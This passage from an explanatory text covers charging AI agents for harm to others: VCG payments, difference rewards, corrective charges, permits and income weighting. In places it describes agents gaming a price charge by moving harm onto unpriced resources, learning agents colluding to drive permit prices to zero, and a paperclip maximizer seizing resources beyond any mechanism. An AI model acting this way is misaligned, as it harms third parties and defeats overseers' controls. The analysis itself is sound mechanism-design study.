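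Ng and colleagues proved that each agent does best by submitting its true valuation if all the others do the same. This is weaker than the guarantee for a one-off VCG decision, where an agent does best by telling the truth even when others lie. The proof assumes that every agent knows exactly how the environment works and can predict what the others will value at later steps. If no valuation is ever negative, an agent can also expect to be no worse off for taking part.

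Ng and colleagues called these assumptions extreme. They tried several valuation rules that needed less knowledge, but each either did not always maximize total value or gave agents a reason to misreport. For practical use, they proposed agents that learn to predict rewards and payments from experience. They also cited an earlier finding that truthful reporting is harder to secure while agents are still learning what they value.

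### Would the charge stop a paperclip maximizer?

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI system that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything within reach into them. Ng and colleagues argued that a VCG charge could stop it. As paperclips pile up, the system should get less reward for each new one, while the other agents that production threatens, human and artificial, place more and more value on stopping it. When they together value stopping production more than the maximizer values continuing, the mechanism selects the action that ends production.

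Suppose each batch of paperclips is worth 100 to the maximizer, however many it has made. The first batch causes other agents no loss, and each later batch causes a loss 1 greater than the one before. If the maximizer is charged for these losses, it stops after about 100 batches, when the charge for another batch reaches 100. The argument therefore doesn't need the maximizer's reward per batch to fall, and in the usual version of the story it never does.

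If the developer had multiplied all the maximizer's rewards by 1,000, the system would behave exactly as before when acting alone. Under the mechanism, it would continue for about 100,000 batches, because the same preferences would count 1,000 times as much against everyone else's losses. Attainable utility preservation divides its penalty by a scale to avoid this kind of dependence on units. VCG can't do that, because it has to add up different agents' values in one currency.

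Ng and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. Their argument requires agents to be more or less evenly matched, and they wrote that social controls can't stop a single superintelligent agent whose welfare dominates that of all the others. Such dominance could arise by design, by accident or because early winners keep winning. They also cited a theorem that in an efficient system of learning agents that discount the future at different rates, the most patient agent eventually becomes the "dictator" and the system does what that agent prefers.

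The people at risk must also foresee the danger. In the tunnel example, an agent that can see 50 steps ahead puts no value on a treasure 100 steps away. Similarly, a town that doesn't foresee the loss of its water supply would report that stopping the factory is worth nothing to it, and the maximizer would pay nothing for the water.

The remaining difficulty is enforcement. Ng and colleagues stated that there is no fundamental way to impose the mechanism on powerful agents "in the wild", outside platforms built for the purpose. A maximizer that can seize steel has no reason to submit a valuation for it first. The argument is therefore best read as a claim about agents that already have to act through the mechanism, and for them it is reasonable. Ng and colleagues presented the charge as an addition to controls on each agent's goals.

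### Difference rewards

A simpler relative of the Clarke payment comes from work on teams of learning agents. In 1999 David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described what researchers now call difference rewards. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses the name "wonderful life utility", because the reward resembles the change in the world's total score if an agent "had never existed". In its basic form it is:

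Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i)

G is a score for the whole system, z is what all the agents do, and "z without i" is z with agent i's action replaced by a fixed one, such as doing nothing.

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so anything agent i does to raise G raises its own reward by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes this property as being aligned with G. Truthful reporting in VCG relies on the same reasoning. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) lists the VCG payment alongside reinforcement learning's counterfactual baseline in a dictionary of ideas that the two fields study under different names.

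The designers could give every agent G as its reward, and the agents would be just as well aligned, but they would learn slowly. Suppose a better route for one van adds 1 point to a fleet's total, while the actions of 999 other vans move the total up or down by 50 each day. The agent driving that van can hardly tell that its route helped. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that subtracting the second term removes some of the noise from the other agents, which leaves a clearer signal of the agent's own effect.

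The basic difference reward differs from a Clarke payment mainly in holding everyone else's actions fixed when the agent is removed. The Clarke payment assumes the others make the best use of what the agent leaves behind. In the pool, holding their actions fixed means the others would keep using 60 hours and leave 40 idle, so removing the agent would not benefit them. The agent would get a difference reward of $320, with nothing deducted for the $160 loss. The loss is deducted only if G includes a system that automatically reassigns idle hours.

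Difference rewards don't require anyone to report anything, because the designer writes G. This works for a fleet of vans with one owner, but the laboratories and studios have their own purposes, which the designer would have to learn before writing them into G.

### The costs of an exact charge

The price charge uses one number per resource, but the exact charge requires everybody's values. In Gul and Stacchetti's auction, each buyer must report a value for every possible bundle, which means 2ᵐ − 1 numbers for m different objects, or more than a million for 20 different machines. The pool is easier only because its hours are interchangeable.

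Truthful reporting also depends on everyone paying. If the designers deduct a Clarke payment from the AI agent's reward but give the laboratories their hours for free, a laboratory can exaggerate its needs without being charged for it and make the agent seem more harmful than it is.

Some losses are hard even for an honest person to report. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, describes 100 people who each choose whether to drive or walk. Driving gives the driver 10 units of benefit but does 100 units of environmental damage, shared equally by all 100 people. A driver bears only 1 unit of that damage, so everyone drives. A VCG tax of 99 units, equal to the damage to the other 99 people, would make everyone walk. But the textbook notes that real environmental damage may occur far in the future or in distant places, so the right tax depends on how society weighs those losses.

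*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG fails for agents whose preferences change with their prompts, because the mechanism assumes that each agent has a single valuation to report. A language model would value an hour differently if told to save money than if told to save time. The problem seems less serious when a model acts for one customer under fixed instructions, since the values that matter are then the customer's.

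The payments also take work to compute. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), which studies a market for sharing out cuts to grid access, notes that VCG requires one optimization with all participants and one more for each participant, with that participant left out. A market with 1,000 participants would need 1,001 optimizations. An auditor who wants only one agent's charge needs two, although each may be difficult. The paper uses VCG as a benchmark for practical payment rules and doesn't propose it for daily operation.

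Approximate answers take less computation but weaken the guarantee. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) tests a system that generates one image to serve several advertisers. To charge an advertiser, the system generates another image without that advertiser and compares how well the others do in each. Because the sampled images are not exactly the best, advertisers can no longer be sure that bidding truthfully is best for them. In the tests, the payments still performed reasonably well, though not as well as a rule that takes more computation.

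The payments also create two problems. If the agent's $160 goes to the laboratories and studios as compensation, and a laboratory's compensation rises with the loss it reports, the laboratory has a reason to overstate its loss. In other cases the mechanism pays out more than it collects. Suppose a seller values an hour at $5 and a buyer values it at $8, and neither pays anything if they don't trade. In Ng and colleagues' version of the mechanism for such a sale, the buyer pays $5 and the seller receives $8, so somebody else has to provide the other $3.

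Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) confirm in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that mechanisms in this family generally don't balance their budgets. Makowski and Ostroy proved in 1987 that perfect competition is the only VCG mechanism that balances its budget and that everyone would join voluntarily. An alternative called AGV, described in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026), does balance its budget. It pays each agent the expected effect of its report on the others and collects that money from them in equal shares. However, under AGV an agent can be sure that reporting truthfully is best only if the others are truthful. Budget balance doesn't matter if designers use the $160 only as a deduction from an AI agent's reward, because no money changes hands.

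Collusion corrupts the measurement. In the auction for one machine, the bidder at $100 could pay the other bidder $30 not to bid. The winner's Clarke payment would fall from $90 to zero, and an auditor would conclude that nobody else wanted the machine. Learning agents may collude without an agreement. In a simulation by Ng and colleagues, two agents with a shared profit motive learned to push the price of pollution permits to zero without communicating.

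In *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, Rothkopf (2007) concluded that research has limited practical value if it insists on keeping telling the truth as everyone's best strategy and compromises on the other practical problems. The economist Hagen showed that in procurement, if suppliers can pass money and goods among themselves, a buyer who wants a rule they can't manipulate must offer a fixed price per unit. This lends some support to the price charge, which also uses a fixed price per unit, although Hagen's agents sell units while an AI agent in the pool uses them.

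## Harms and goods that have no price

The price charge leaves out any harm or good that has no price, however much other people lose. A Clarke payment can cover such losses, but only if the people affected know about the losses and report their value.

### Why prices are missing or too low

Some things have no price because nobody owns them. An agent that runs a trawler has to pay for diesel, nets and crew, but fish still in the sea are free. Each tonne it lands leaves fewer fish to breed, so every boat will catch less next year. Nobody owns clean air either. If the retailer's agent hires a diesel lorry and leaves it idling outside a school, the price charge includes the fuel but not the harm from the fumes.

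Privacy, trust and attention belong to someone, but an agent can use them up without buying them. Suppose it emails 10,000 people and takes half a minute from each. Sending the emails costs about a dollar, but the recipients lose 83 hours, worth about $1,670 at $20 an hour. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, argue that attention is a commons, a shared resource that overuse can damage. A person can attend to only one thing at a time, and notifications make it hard to stop others from taking that attention.

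Attention has a price in one sense, because platforms sell it to advertisers. But an agent that buys an advertisement pays the platform, and the price depends on what the slot is worth to rival advertisers, not on how the interruption affects the viewer. Similarly, Faivre and Cen point out that firms gain from using personal data while the people it describes bear the risk of leaks and identity theft. An agent that copies a customer database would pay a few cents for storage, and that price doesn't reflect the risk to the customers.

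Goods for future people lack a price because those people can't bid today. Owners sometimes hold supply back for them. Someone who owns an oil field and expects the price to rise will leave some oil in the ground, so today's price reflects some future demand. This works only for things that someone can own and store, and only if future buyers will spend enough. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) shows how it can fail even with a single owner. In its five-year example, the owner of a whole fishery does best by fishing as hard as possible if buyers' spending starts at more than 47.5 times its level in any later month. The stock then drops below a thousandth of its natural level in five months. Few markets collapse that fast, but the example shows that ownership alone doesn't protect a resource for people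 who will have little to spend.

In other cases a price exists, but a public authority has set it too low. Faivre and Cen explain that utilities often charge for water only the cost of building and running the pipes, because many people regard clean water as a human right. Data centres generally use the same drinking water for cooling. Suppose a town charges $2 per cubic metre, and in a drought another cubic metre would be worth $9 to a vegetable grower. An agent that uses a cubic metre adds $2 to its price charge but costs the grower $9. This gap is easier to overlook than a missing price, because the resource appears on the agent's list and the agent seems to have paid for it.

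Some harms take almost no resources to cause, such as breaking a vase or spreading a false rumour. If an agent falsely posts that a food bank is handing out spoiled meat, the post uses a tiny fraction of a cent's worth of electricity, but donors may stop giving and families may go without meals. The price charge is accurate for everything the agent used but leaves out nearly all of the harm.

### How a charge can increase harm

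When designers subtract the price charge from an agent's reward, the agent gains by replacing priced inputs with free ones.

Suppose the retailer's agent has to store ten pallets for a day. It can rent warehouse space at $3 a pallet, which is also what the space is worth to the next user. Or it can stack the pallets on the pavement, which is free but slows loading. Blocking the pavement costs pedestrians and nearby shops $8 a pallet.

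| | Warehouse | Pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | $100 | $90 |
| Price charge | $30 | $0 |
| Reward after the charge | $70 | $90 |
| Loss to other people | $30 | $80 |

Without the charge, the agent uses the warehouse because that earns $10 more. The charge makes it move to the pavement, where the loss to other people is $80 instead of $30, but the price charge is zero instead of $30. An auditor who looked only at the charge would conclude that the agent no longer cost other people anything.

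Taxes on AI could cause similar shifts. Faivre and Cen consider a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and developers often bill by. Such a tax would not cover most of the computing used to train models, and it could encourage firms to build their own models instead of paying to use another firm's. A tax on rented computing could lead large firms to build their own data centres, and a tax in one state could move the work to another.

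### Corrective charges

The most direct repair is to add the missing price. A corrective charge, also called a Pigouvian charge after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to third parties. With corrective charges added, the agent's reward becomes:

R′(a) = R(a) − λ · (Σᵢ pᵢ qᵢ(a) + Σⱼ hⱼ eⱼ(a))

The first sum is the price charge. In the second, eⱼ(a) is the amount of unpriced effect j that plan a causes, and hⱼ is the estimated harm per unit. For water that costs $2 and is worth $9, h would be the $7 difference. For pallets on the pavement, h would be $8 a pallet, although any charge above $2 would make the agent choose the warehouse instead. A rough estimate is therefore good enough when the agent has only two options. Accuracy matters more when the agent can choose any amount.

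Ng and colleagues give an example of that kind with two oil refineries. Each makes 20 cents of profit on a litre of fuel and can produce up to 100 million litres a day. When the cleaner refinery produces y million litres, its greenhouse gas emissions are:

s(y) = y³/5 − 12y² + 200y + 888

The dirtier refinery emits twice as much for the same output. Each unit of emissions does $190 of harm.

With no charge, both refineries run at full capacity and emit 302,664 units a day. They make $40 million in profit and do $57.5 million of harm. If they have to pay $190 per unit emitted, each expands only until the profit on another litre equals the charge for the emissions it causes. The cleaner refinery then produces about 63 million litres and the dirtier one about 51 million. Ng and colleagues use those rounded outputs to calculate total emissions of 28,682 units, but the total without rounding is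 about 28,000.

Fuel production falls by 43% and emissions fall by 91%, because the last litres at each refinery are by far the dirtiest. Profit minus harm rises from -$17.5 million a day to $17.4 million a day. But this result depends on somebody knowing that the harm is $190.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including damage far in the future. It is one of the most studied unpriced harms, but estimates still differ enormously. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, depending on whether it discounted future damage at about 2.5%, 2% or 1.5% a year. In 2022 the economist Kevin Rennert and colleagues estimated an average of $185, with a 90% range from $44 to $413. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig put the cost above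 $1,000 in 2024. The first Trump administration had used figures of roughly $1 to $7, largely because it counted only damage within the United States and discounted future damage more heavily.

At a discount rate of 2.5%, $1,000 of climate damage in a hundred years counts as $85 today, while at 1.5% it counts as $226. Choosing between those rates is partly a judgement about how much future people matter, so better climate science can't fully settle the choice.

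The refineries show what the uncertainty means in practice. The table applies five of these figures to the emissions formula.

| Charge per unit | Emissions per day |
|---|---|
| $44 | 195,000 |
| $120 | 52,000 |
| $190 | 28,000 |
| $340 | 14,000 |
| $413 | 11,000 |

Within a single research team's 90% range, the "correct" charge could leave the refineries emitting 195,000 units a day or 11,000.

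The amounts are smaller for the retailer's agent. The sprawling plan used 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity, priced at $8. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites average US emissions of 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At $190 a tonne, that adds about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.79 for the plan. Across the range of $44 to $413 a tonne, it adds $0.65 to $6.07. An auditor could report that range next to the $42 total for the plan's priced resources, since adding a single carbon figure to the total would make an estimate look as reliable as a market price.

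The average also doesn't show where the power came from. Bornstein and Bedi object to a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres because it would penalise those that run on clean energy. It would also give companies a reason to move elsewhere.

### Tradable permits

A government that doesn't trust its estimate of the harm can limit the amount of pollution instead. Under cap-and-trade, it issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of pollution, and companies set the price by trading them. If a permit sells for $100, a company that can avoid a unit of pollution for $50 will do so and sell its permit.

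Ng and colleagues put a cap of 15,000 units a day on their two refineries. The government sells the permits in five lots of 3,000, using second-price auctions. If each refinery bids the full profit it could make from a lot, the cleaner one offers $8.4 million for the first lot and the dirtier one $6.1 million. The cleaner refinery wins and pays $6.1 million. Its next bid is only $1.6 million, because the first lot has already covered its cheapest production. It ends up with 9,000 permits and the dirtier refinery with 6,000. The cleaner refinery makes more fuel but less profit ($3.1 million against $5.3 million), because it won the most expensive lot.

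Ng and colleagues then left the bidding to two reinforcement-learning agents. Only the reward differed between experiments.

| How the refineries bid | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Bid the full profit from each lot | About $750 |
| Learn to maximise own profit | $100 |
| Learn to maximise joint profit | $0 |
| Learn to maximise own profit and minimise the rival's | About $550 |

By the emissions formula, a fixed charge of about $320 would cut the refineries' emissions to roughly 15,000 units. A competitive permit market should therefore settle near that price, but none of the four results is close to it. The agents that shared a reward learned to bid nothing just by observing how many permits each of them held.

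The cap still limited the refineries to 15,000 units of emissions in every case. But the collusion cost the government its revenue and made the permit price useless as a measurement. If a designer had put that price into an agent's price charge, polluting would have appeared to cost other people nothing.

Even with a cap, the government still has to estimate harm when it decides how many permits to issue. If each unit does $190 of damage, 15,000 permits are too few, and the refineries should emit about 28,000 units. If the damage is $320, the cap is about right.

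Bornstein and Bedi, who propose a permit system for AI computing, note that most large carbon markets, including those in the European Union, China and California, give permits away. Free permits are meant to stop companies from moving to places with looser rules. Some systems base a company's share on its past emissions, while others allow a set amount of pollution for each unit of output. A free permit still has an opportunity cost, because its holder could sell it. An agent that uses one should therefore be charged the market price, even if its owner paid nothing for it.

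### Bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can sometimes deal with an externality without a tax or a cap. Suppose a bakery gains $50 a day by burning cheap, smoky fuel, and the smoke costs the laundry next door $80. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the bakery would have to offer it at least $80 a day to accept the smoke, which is more than the bakery gains, so the bakery changes fuel. If the bakery has a right to make smoke, the laundry can pay it $60 a day to stop, and both gain. The smoke stops in both cases, and the right only determines which business pays for that.

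Bargaining works only if both sides know who has the right and can reach a deal with little effort or expense. Suppose the same $80 of harm falls on 8,000 households at a cent each. No household will spend an evening negotiating over a cent, and each would prefer the others to pay. Most losses without prices are similarly hard to bargain over. The 10,000 people who got the agent's email can't meet to bargain with the agent, and people who haven't been born can't bargain.

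Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, argue that corrective charges and bargaining both break down when people are uncertain about the harm and know different things about it. They propose payments that depend on how things turn out:

payment to firm i = (aᵢ − A) × p(Ω)

Here aᵢ is how much firm i does to help, A is the average across all firms, and Ω is a result everyone can observe, such as the state of a river. The regulator announces the price schedule p(Ω) in advance. Suppose three firms remove 10, 6 and 2 tonnes of waste, so the average is 6. If the river is still in bad condition at the end of the year, the price is $50 a tonne. The firm that removed 10 tonnes receives $200, the firm that removed 2 pays $200, and the firm that removed 6 neither pays nor receives. If the river has recovered, the price might be only $10 a tonne.

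The payments always add up to zero, and the regulator doesn't need to know what each firm knows. A firm that expects a bad year has a reason to do more without telling anyone why. Andrei and Garlappi prove that no planner could do better while firms keep their information to themselves. The regulator still has to know how much society values a cleaner river and how much the firms' efforts improve it. The proof also assumes that each firm is too small to affect the average, so it doesn't cover a single dominant agent.

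### Prices set by a learning system

Danassis and colleagues tried to use machine learning to find a missing price. They simulated a fishery with four kinds of fish and eight harvesters, each run by its own reinforcement-learning agent. At every step, a harvester saw only the last prices, its own last efforts and its earnings, then decided how hard to fish for each kind. New buyers arrived each time with random budgets and tastes. An unfished stock settled at a natural level, and the more the harvesters took, the more slowly it recovered.

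In the comparison case, prices simply cleared the market. In the others, a ninth learning agent, the "policymaker", set the prices. It could see the fish stocks, which market prices left out, as well as the harvesters' efforts and the buyers' budgets and tastes. One version gave equal weight to the harvesters' income, the buyers' satisfaction, fairness and the health of the stocks. Another was rewarded only for the stocks. The researchers ran everything eight times, with up to 500 steps per episode. These are the results when fish were scarce:

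| | Market prices | Policymaker, equal weights | Policymaker, stocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall below the natural level | 97.3% | 82.1% | 63.3% |
| Episodes in which a stock ran out | 9.79% | 4.59% | 2.24% |
| Shortest episode, in steps | 48 | 180 | 258 |

The learned prices made permanent collapse much less common, but even the best version left the stocks at little more than a third of their natural level.

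When fish were more plentiful, the shortfall was 34% at market prices, 28.5% with equal weights and 26% with only the stocks counted. With equal weights, harvesters and buyers were each about 7% worse off than at market prices, and about 14% of the catch went unsold. Counting only the stocks cut harvesters' income by 31%, while buyers did slightly better than before.

With equal weights, the policymaker's prices also differed from market prices by an average of 170% to 437%, depending on the fish. Danassis and colleagues reduced this to between 17% and 20% by penalising the policymaker for departing from the market, and they suggest that such a "nudge" would be easier to adopt. They report that it did little harm to the other goals, but in their own figures the shortfall went back up to 33.6%, almost the same as at market prices. In this fishery, a price that protected the fish had to be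 very different from the market price.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) used a subsidy instead of a charge. In a small simulation, an agent moves along a line towards a goal and tries only to reach it quickly. It can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute moderately, or follow a detour that takes extra time but removes pollution. The pollution builds up and harms a second party, the principal, at every step and again at the end.

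Without payments, the agent learned to move fast nearly all the time. Helou then had the principal pay a flat subsidy for each detour, set to cover what the detour cost the agent. The agent began taking detours early in each episode, the final pollution level fell, and the two parties' combined reward rose.

Helou also describes how a principal could find the right payment without knowing the agent's goals. It offers different amounts over many episodes and watches which ones change the agent's choice. The smallest payment that works is:

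payment = value to the agent of its best action − value to the agent of the action the principal wants

If moving fast is worth 10 to the agent and the detour is worth 7, the payment is 3. Helou proves that the average loss compared with the best possible outcome shrinks towards zero if the agent learns well enough and keeps visiting every situation.

This can change what an agent does, but it doesn't measure impact. The payment of 3 reflects the agent's cost of avoiding the pollution, whether the pollution does 4 units of harm or 4,000. A flat subsidy also doesn't vary with the amount of pollution, so if it were slightly too high, the agent could profit from detours when there was nothing to clean up.

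### Which AI harms could have a charge

Faivre and Cen reviewed the main harms AI might impose on third parties and why each is hard to measure. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to charge for.

| Harm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Electricity and water use | Meters show the quantity, but not how much of it is for AI or how scarce local supplies are |
| Emissions and electronic waste | The harm depends on the energy source and a long supply chain |
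| Lost jobs | It is hard to tell whether AI replaced workers or helped them |
| False information | The damage is spread thinly and hard to trace to a particular output |
| Discrimination | Individual cases are hard to observe or link to a particular system |
| Loss of privacy | Victims may not know about it, and the harm may appear years later |
| Cyberattacks | Nobody knows in advance which abilities attackers will use |
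| Catastrophe | Both the probability and the damage are speculative |

Only the top two rows come close to having a quantity that a designer could multiply by a price. Even for those rows, the price should vary by place, since a litre of water matters more in a desert town than beside a large lake.

Faivre and Cen object in principle to putting a price on some harms. A charge for discrimination, they argue, would suggest that a company may discriminate as much as it likes if it pays. They say the same of privacy, where the victim's loss may be so much larger than any realistic payment that a tax would trivialise it. If these harms are simply left out of the charge, the agent treats them as free, so a rule has to forbid them, whatever the reward.

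Deposits are another option for harms that are hard to value in advance. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model causes no safety problems within a set time. This avoids having to price each harmful act beforehand, though someone still has to set the size of the deposit and decide what counts as a problem.

### Whether pricing only some effects helps

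No list of prices will ever be complete, so designers have to decide whether a partial charge is better than none. Faivre and Cen say that a uniform charge may be the best available approximation when the exact harm varies from place to place. But they add that it can also misprice the harm and cause further waste, for example by discouraging water use where water is plentiful and barely affecting it where water is scarce.

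Economic theory doesn't support either side in general. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for an efficient market fails, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. A correct price for warehouse space is one of those conditions, and in the pavement example, meeting it made the outcome worse.

The answer depends largely on how much of the activity moves to something unpriced. In that example, each pallet that leaves the warehouse saves other people $3, and each pallet that ends up on the pavement costs them $8. If a share d of the pallets leaving the warehouse goes to the pavement and the agent simply doesn't store the rest, the charge reduces total harm when:

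8d < 3

The charge therefore helps if fewer than 37.5% of those pallets end up on the pavement. The agent moved all of them because it had to store ten pallets somewhere.

A partial charge is safer when the priced input and the unpriced harm rise and fall together. Computing hours use electricity and cooling water, so an agent that cuts its hours to reduce the charge will usually also cause less pollution and use less water. The designer's most urgent job is therefore to look for free substitutes for whatever the agent pays for, and to price or forbid them. The designer of a simulated workshop can probably list them all, but an agent with internet access has far more ways to avoid paying and may find some that the designer never considered.

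## Whose losses a price counts

The food bank that could offer only $1 for a $3 pallet space had no effect on the price, however badly it needed the space. Prices reflect willingness to pay, which depends on money as well as need. Lozada (2022), in *Non-monetary Valuation*, prefers "willingness and ability to pay", because the shorter phrase might suggest that poor residents of Cancer Alley, a polluted stretch of Louisiana, live there because they don't mind pollution, when they actually live there because they lack wealth.

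### The same loss at two incomes

Suppose a cleaner earns $20,000 a year and a surgeon earns $200,000, and an evening without air conditioning would make them equally miserable. Suppose also that well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Losing a given percentage of income then does the same harm to anyone. If the hot evening is as bad as losing a share s of a year's income y, the most a person would pay to avoid it, w, is given by:

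ln(y − w) = ln(y) + ln(1 − s), so w = s · y

If s is 0.01%, the cleaner would pay $2 and the surgeon $20. The surgeon earns and would pay ten times as much as the cleaner, although both lose the same amount of well-being.

If electricity for the evening costs $5, a low-paid cleaner has already switched off the air conditioning because of the price. An AI agent that then buys a little more electricity takes it from someone who values an evening's use at about $5, so the price correctly measures that person's loss in dollars. But the price is the same whether that person is rich or poor, and $5 provides ten times as much well-being to someone on the cleaner's income as to a rich person.

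The surgeon's loss counts ten times as much as the cleaner's because both are measured in money. Lozada quotes the economist Kjell Arne Brekke's point that measuring in money favours the people who value money least. If both work 2,000 hours a year, the cleaner's $2 and the surgeon's $20 are each 12 minutes' pay, so their losses are equal when measured in working time.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

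The usual defence of adding up dollars is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Moving the air conditioning from the cleaner to the surgeon passes because the surgeon could pay the cleaner $10 and both would gain. If the surgeon keeps the $10, the test still shows a net gain of $18, although the surgeon gains only as much well-being as the cleaner loses.

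Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, argued that anyone relying on this test must assume that gains and losses fall on people at random over the years, so that changes that pass tend to improve everyone's prospects. Railton found this assumption hard to accept because the test does nothing to stop inequality from growing without limit. Lozada constructs a two-person example in which applying Kaldor's version of the test twice approves taking everything from one person.

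Railton also rejected the cost-benefit test as a minimum requirement. Returning land to people whose grandparents lost it unjustly might be right even if it benefits them by less than it costs the present owners. He thought cost-benefit analysis was better used as a source of information, with gains and losses reported separately for each group.

Alfred Marshall responded to the problem of unequal incomes by saying that an allowance for wealth is "seldom needed in considering large groups of people", because, as Friedman explains, he expected the differences to average out. That is plausible for a change that affects a whole country, but much less so for an agent that can choose where to take its resources. Suppose an agent needs a plot for its vans, and the rent is $10 a day in a poor district and $100 in a rich one. If the residents' incomes also differ tenfold, losing either plot may reduce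 their well-being by the same amount. An agent trying to reduce its price charge will pick the poor district every time, and other agents with the same aim will too, so the differences won't average out.

Another answer, which Friedman attributes to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, is to leave redistribution to taxes. Taxing the rich to help the poor weakens people's incentive to earn. A government that wants the greatest total well-being will therefore redistribute until the benefit of transferring one more dollar only just makes up for that harm. Favouring the poor in other decisions weakens the incentive in the same way, and it also wastes money. For example, putting the vans in the rich district would use land worth $90 a day more. It would be better to use the cheaper plot and send the poor district some of the savings.

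This works if someone actually compensates the losers. Friedman calls the argument lovely but is unsure how far it applies to real governments. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, objects that the US Congress often leaves the details of its transfer programmes to agencies, so those agencies can't leave redistribution to someone else. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, quotes a related argument by two researchers at the Tax Law Center, who want tax and transfer rules exempted from the standard US cost-benefit requirements. When an AI agent buys resources in several countries, no single government can tax all the winners and pay all the losers.

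### Distributional weights in official guidance

Analysts can also correct the dollars directly. A distributional weight multiplies each person's gain or loss by a number that is larger for poorer people. The UK government gives this formula in its 2026 manual:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

The exponent is an estimate of how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. An exponent of 1 corresponds to the logarithm in the air-conditioning example. With a national median of $40,000, the two exponents give:

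| | Cleaner | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | $2 | $20 |
| Weighted loss, exponent 1.0 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Weighted loss, exponent 1.3 | $4.92 | $2.47 |

An exponent of 1.0 is the logarithmic case and makes the two losses equal. With an exponent of 1.3, the cleaner's loss counts for twice as much as the surgeon's. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 and cites estimates of up to 1.5. Across that range, a dollar is worth 10 to 32 times as much to the cleaner as to the surgeon.

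UK officials need to clearly analyse the effects on each group's welfare when redistribution is an objective or the distributional effects are highly significant. They don't have to weight every project, but when they use weights, they must also show the unweighted figures. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the 2026 edition's stronger encouragement to use weights where relevant.

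The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to recommend income weighting (McKenney, *Updating Circular A-4*). OMB kept the recommendation after a public consultation, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump's executive order of January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), required OMB to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Agencies using that version are expected to describe distributional effects separately, without income weights. Cordes (2026), who peer-reviewed the revision, considers the 2003 guidance still useful but too narrow.

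Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not...*, objected that the 2023 change shifted the purpose of analysis from efficiency to redistribution. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the nine official reviewers thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised. But *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use weights, and that this would correct a bias against people with low incomes.

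Separate descriptions are a weak substitute if agencies rarely write them. Cecot and Hahn (2022), in *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation*, examined 187 US analyses from October 2003 to January 2021, when the 2003 circular was in force. Only two gave the net benefits for a specific demographic group.

US agencies depart from willingness to pay when lives are at stake. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) reports that they typically valued a "statistical life" at $10 million to $12 million in 2022, so reducing one person's risk of death by one in a million was worth $10 to $12. They have normally used the same figure for US citizens and residents at every income. Under willingness to pay, the surgeon's safety in the logarithmic example would count for ten times as much as the cleaner's.

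A designer could apply weights to a price charge too, but would need to know who loses, which a price list doesn't show. For electricity in one town, the designer might base the weights on the town's median income. For computing hours on a world market, any weight would be largely a guess.

### Paying to avoid a loss and accepting money for it

Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to put up with a loss. With logarithmic well-being, it equals s · y / (1 − s). The table gives both measures for the cleaner.

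| The loss is as bad as losing | Most the cleaner would pay to avoid it | Least the cleaner would accept for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of income | $20 | $20.02 |
| 10% of income | $2,000 | $2,222 |
| 50% of income | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 90% of income | $18,000 | $180,000 |

Willingness to pay can't exceed what a person has, while willingness to accept has no such limit. Experiments have found large gaps between the two. Some economists attribute these gaps to people's attachment to things they already own, but the table shows that a gap can arise without it. Lozada finds that the gap tends to widen as the change being valued gets bigger, and cites work by Michael Hanemann that links it to how easily other goods can replace what was lost. The gap is therefore tiny for a computing hour that anyone can replace for $2, but it may be very large for a home.

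Choosing between the measures means deciding who has the right to what. Suppose an agent's owner would gain $50,000 from a project that would cause the cleaner the harm in the last row. If the owner has the right to go ahead, the project goes ahead, because the cleaner can offer at most $18,000 to stop it. If the cleaner has the right to refuse, the project stops, because the owner would have to pay $180,000 for consent, which is more than the project would gain them. The smoky bakery and the laundry reached the same outcome whoever had the right, but only because the amounts at stake didn't depend on who had it.

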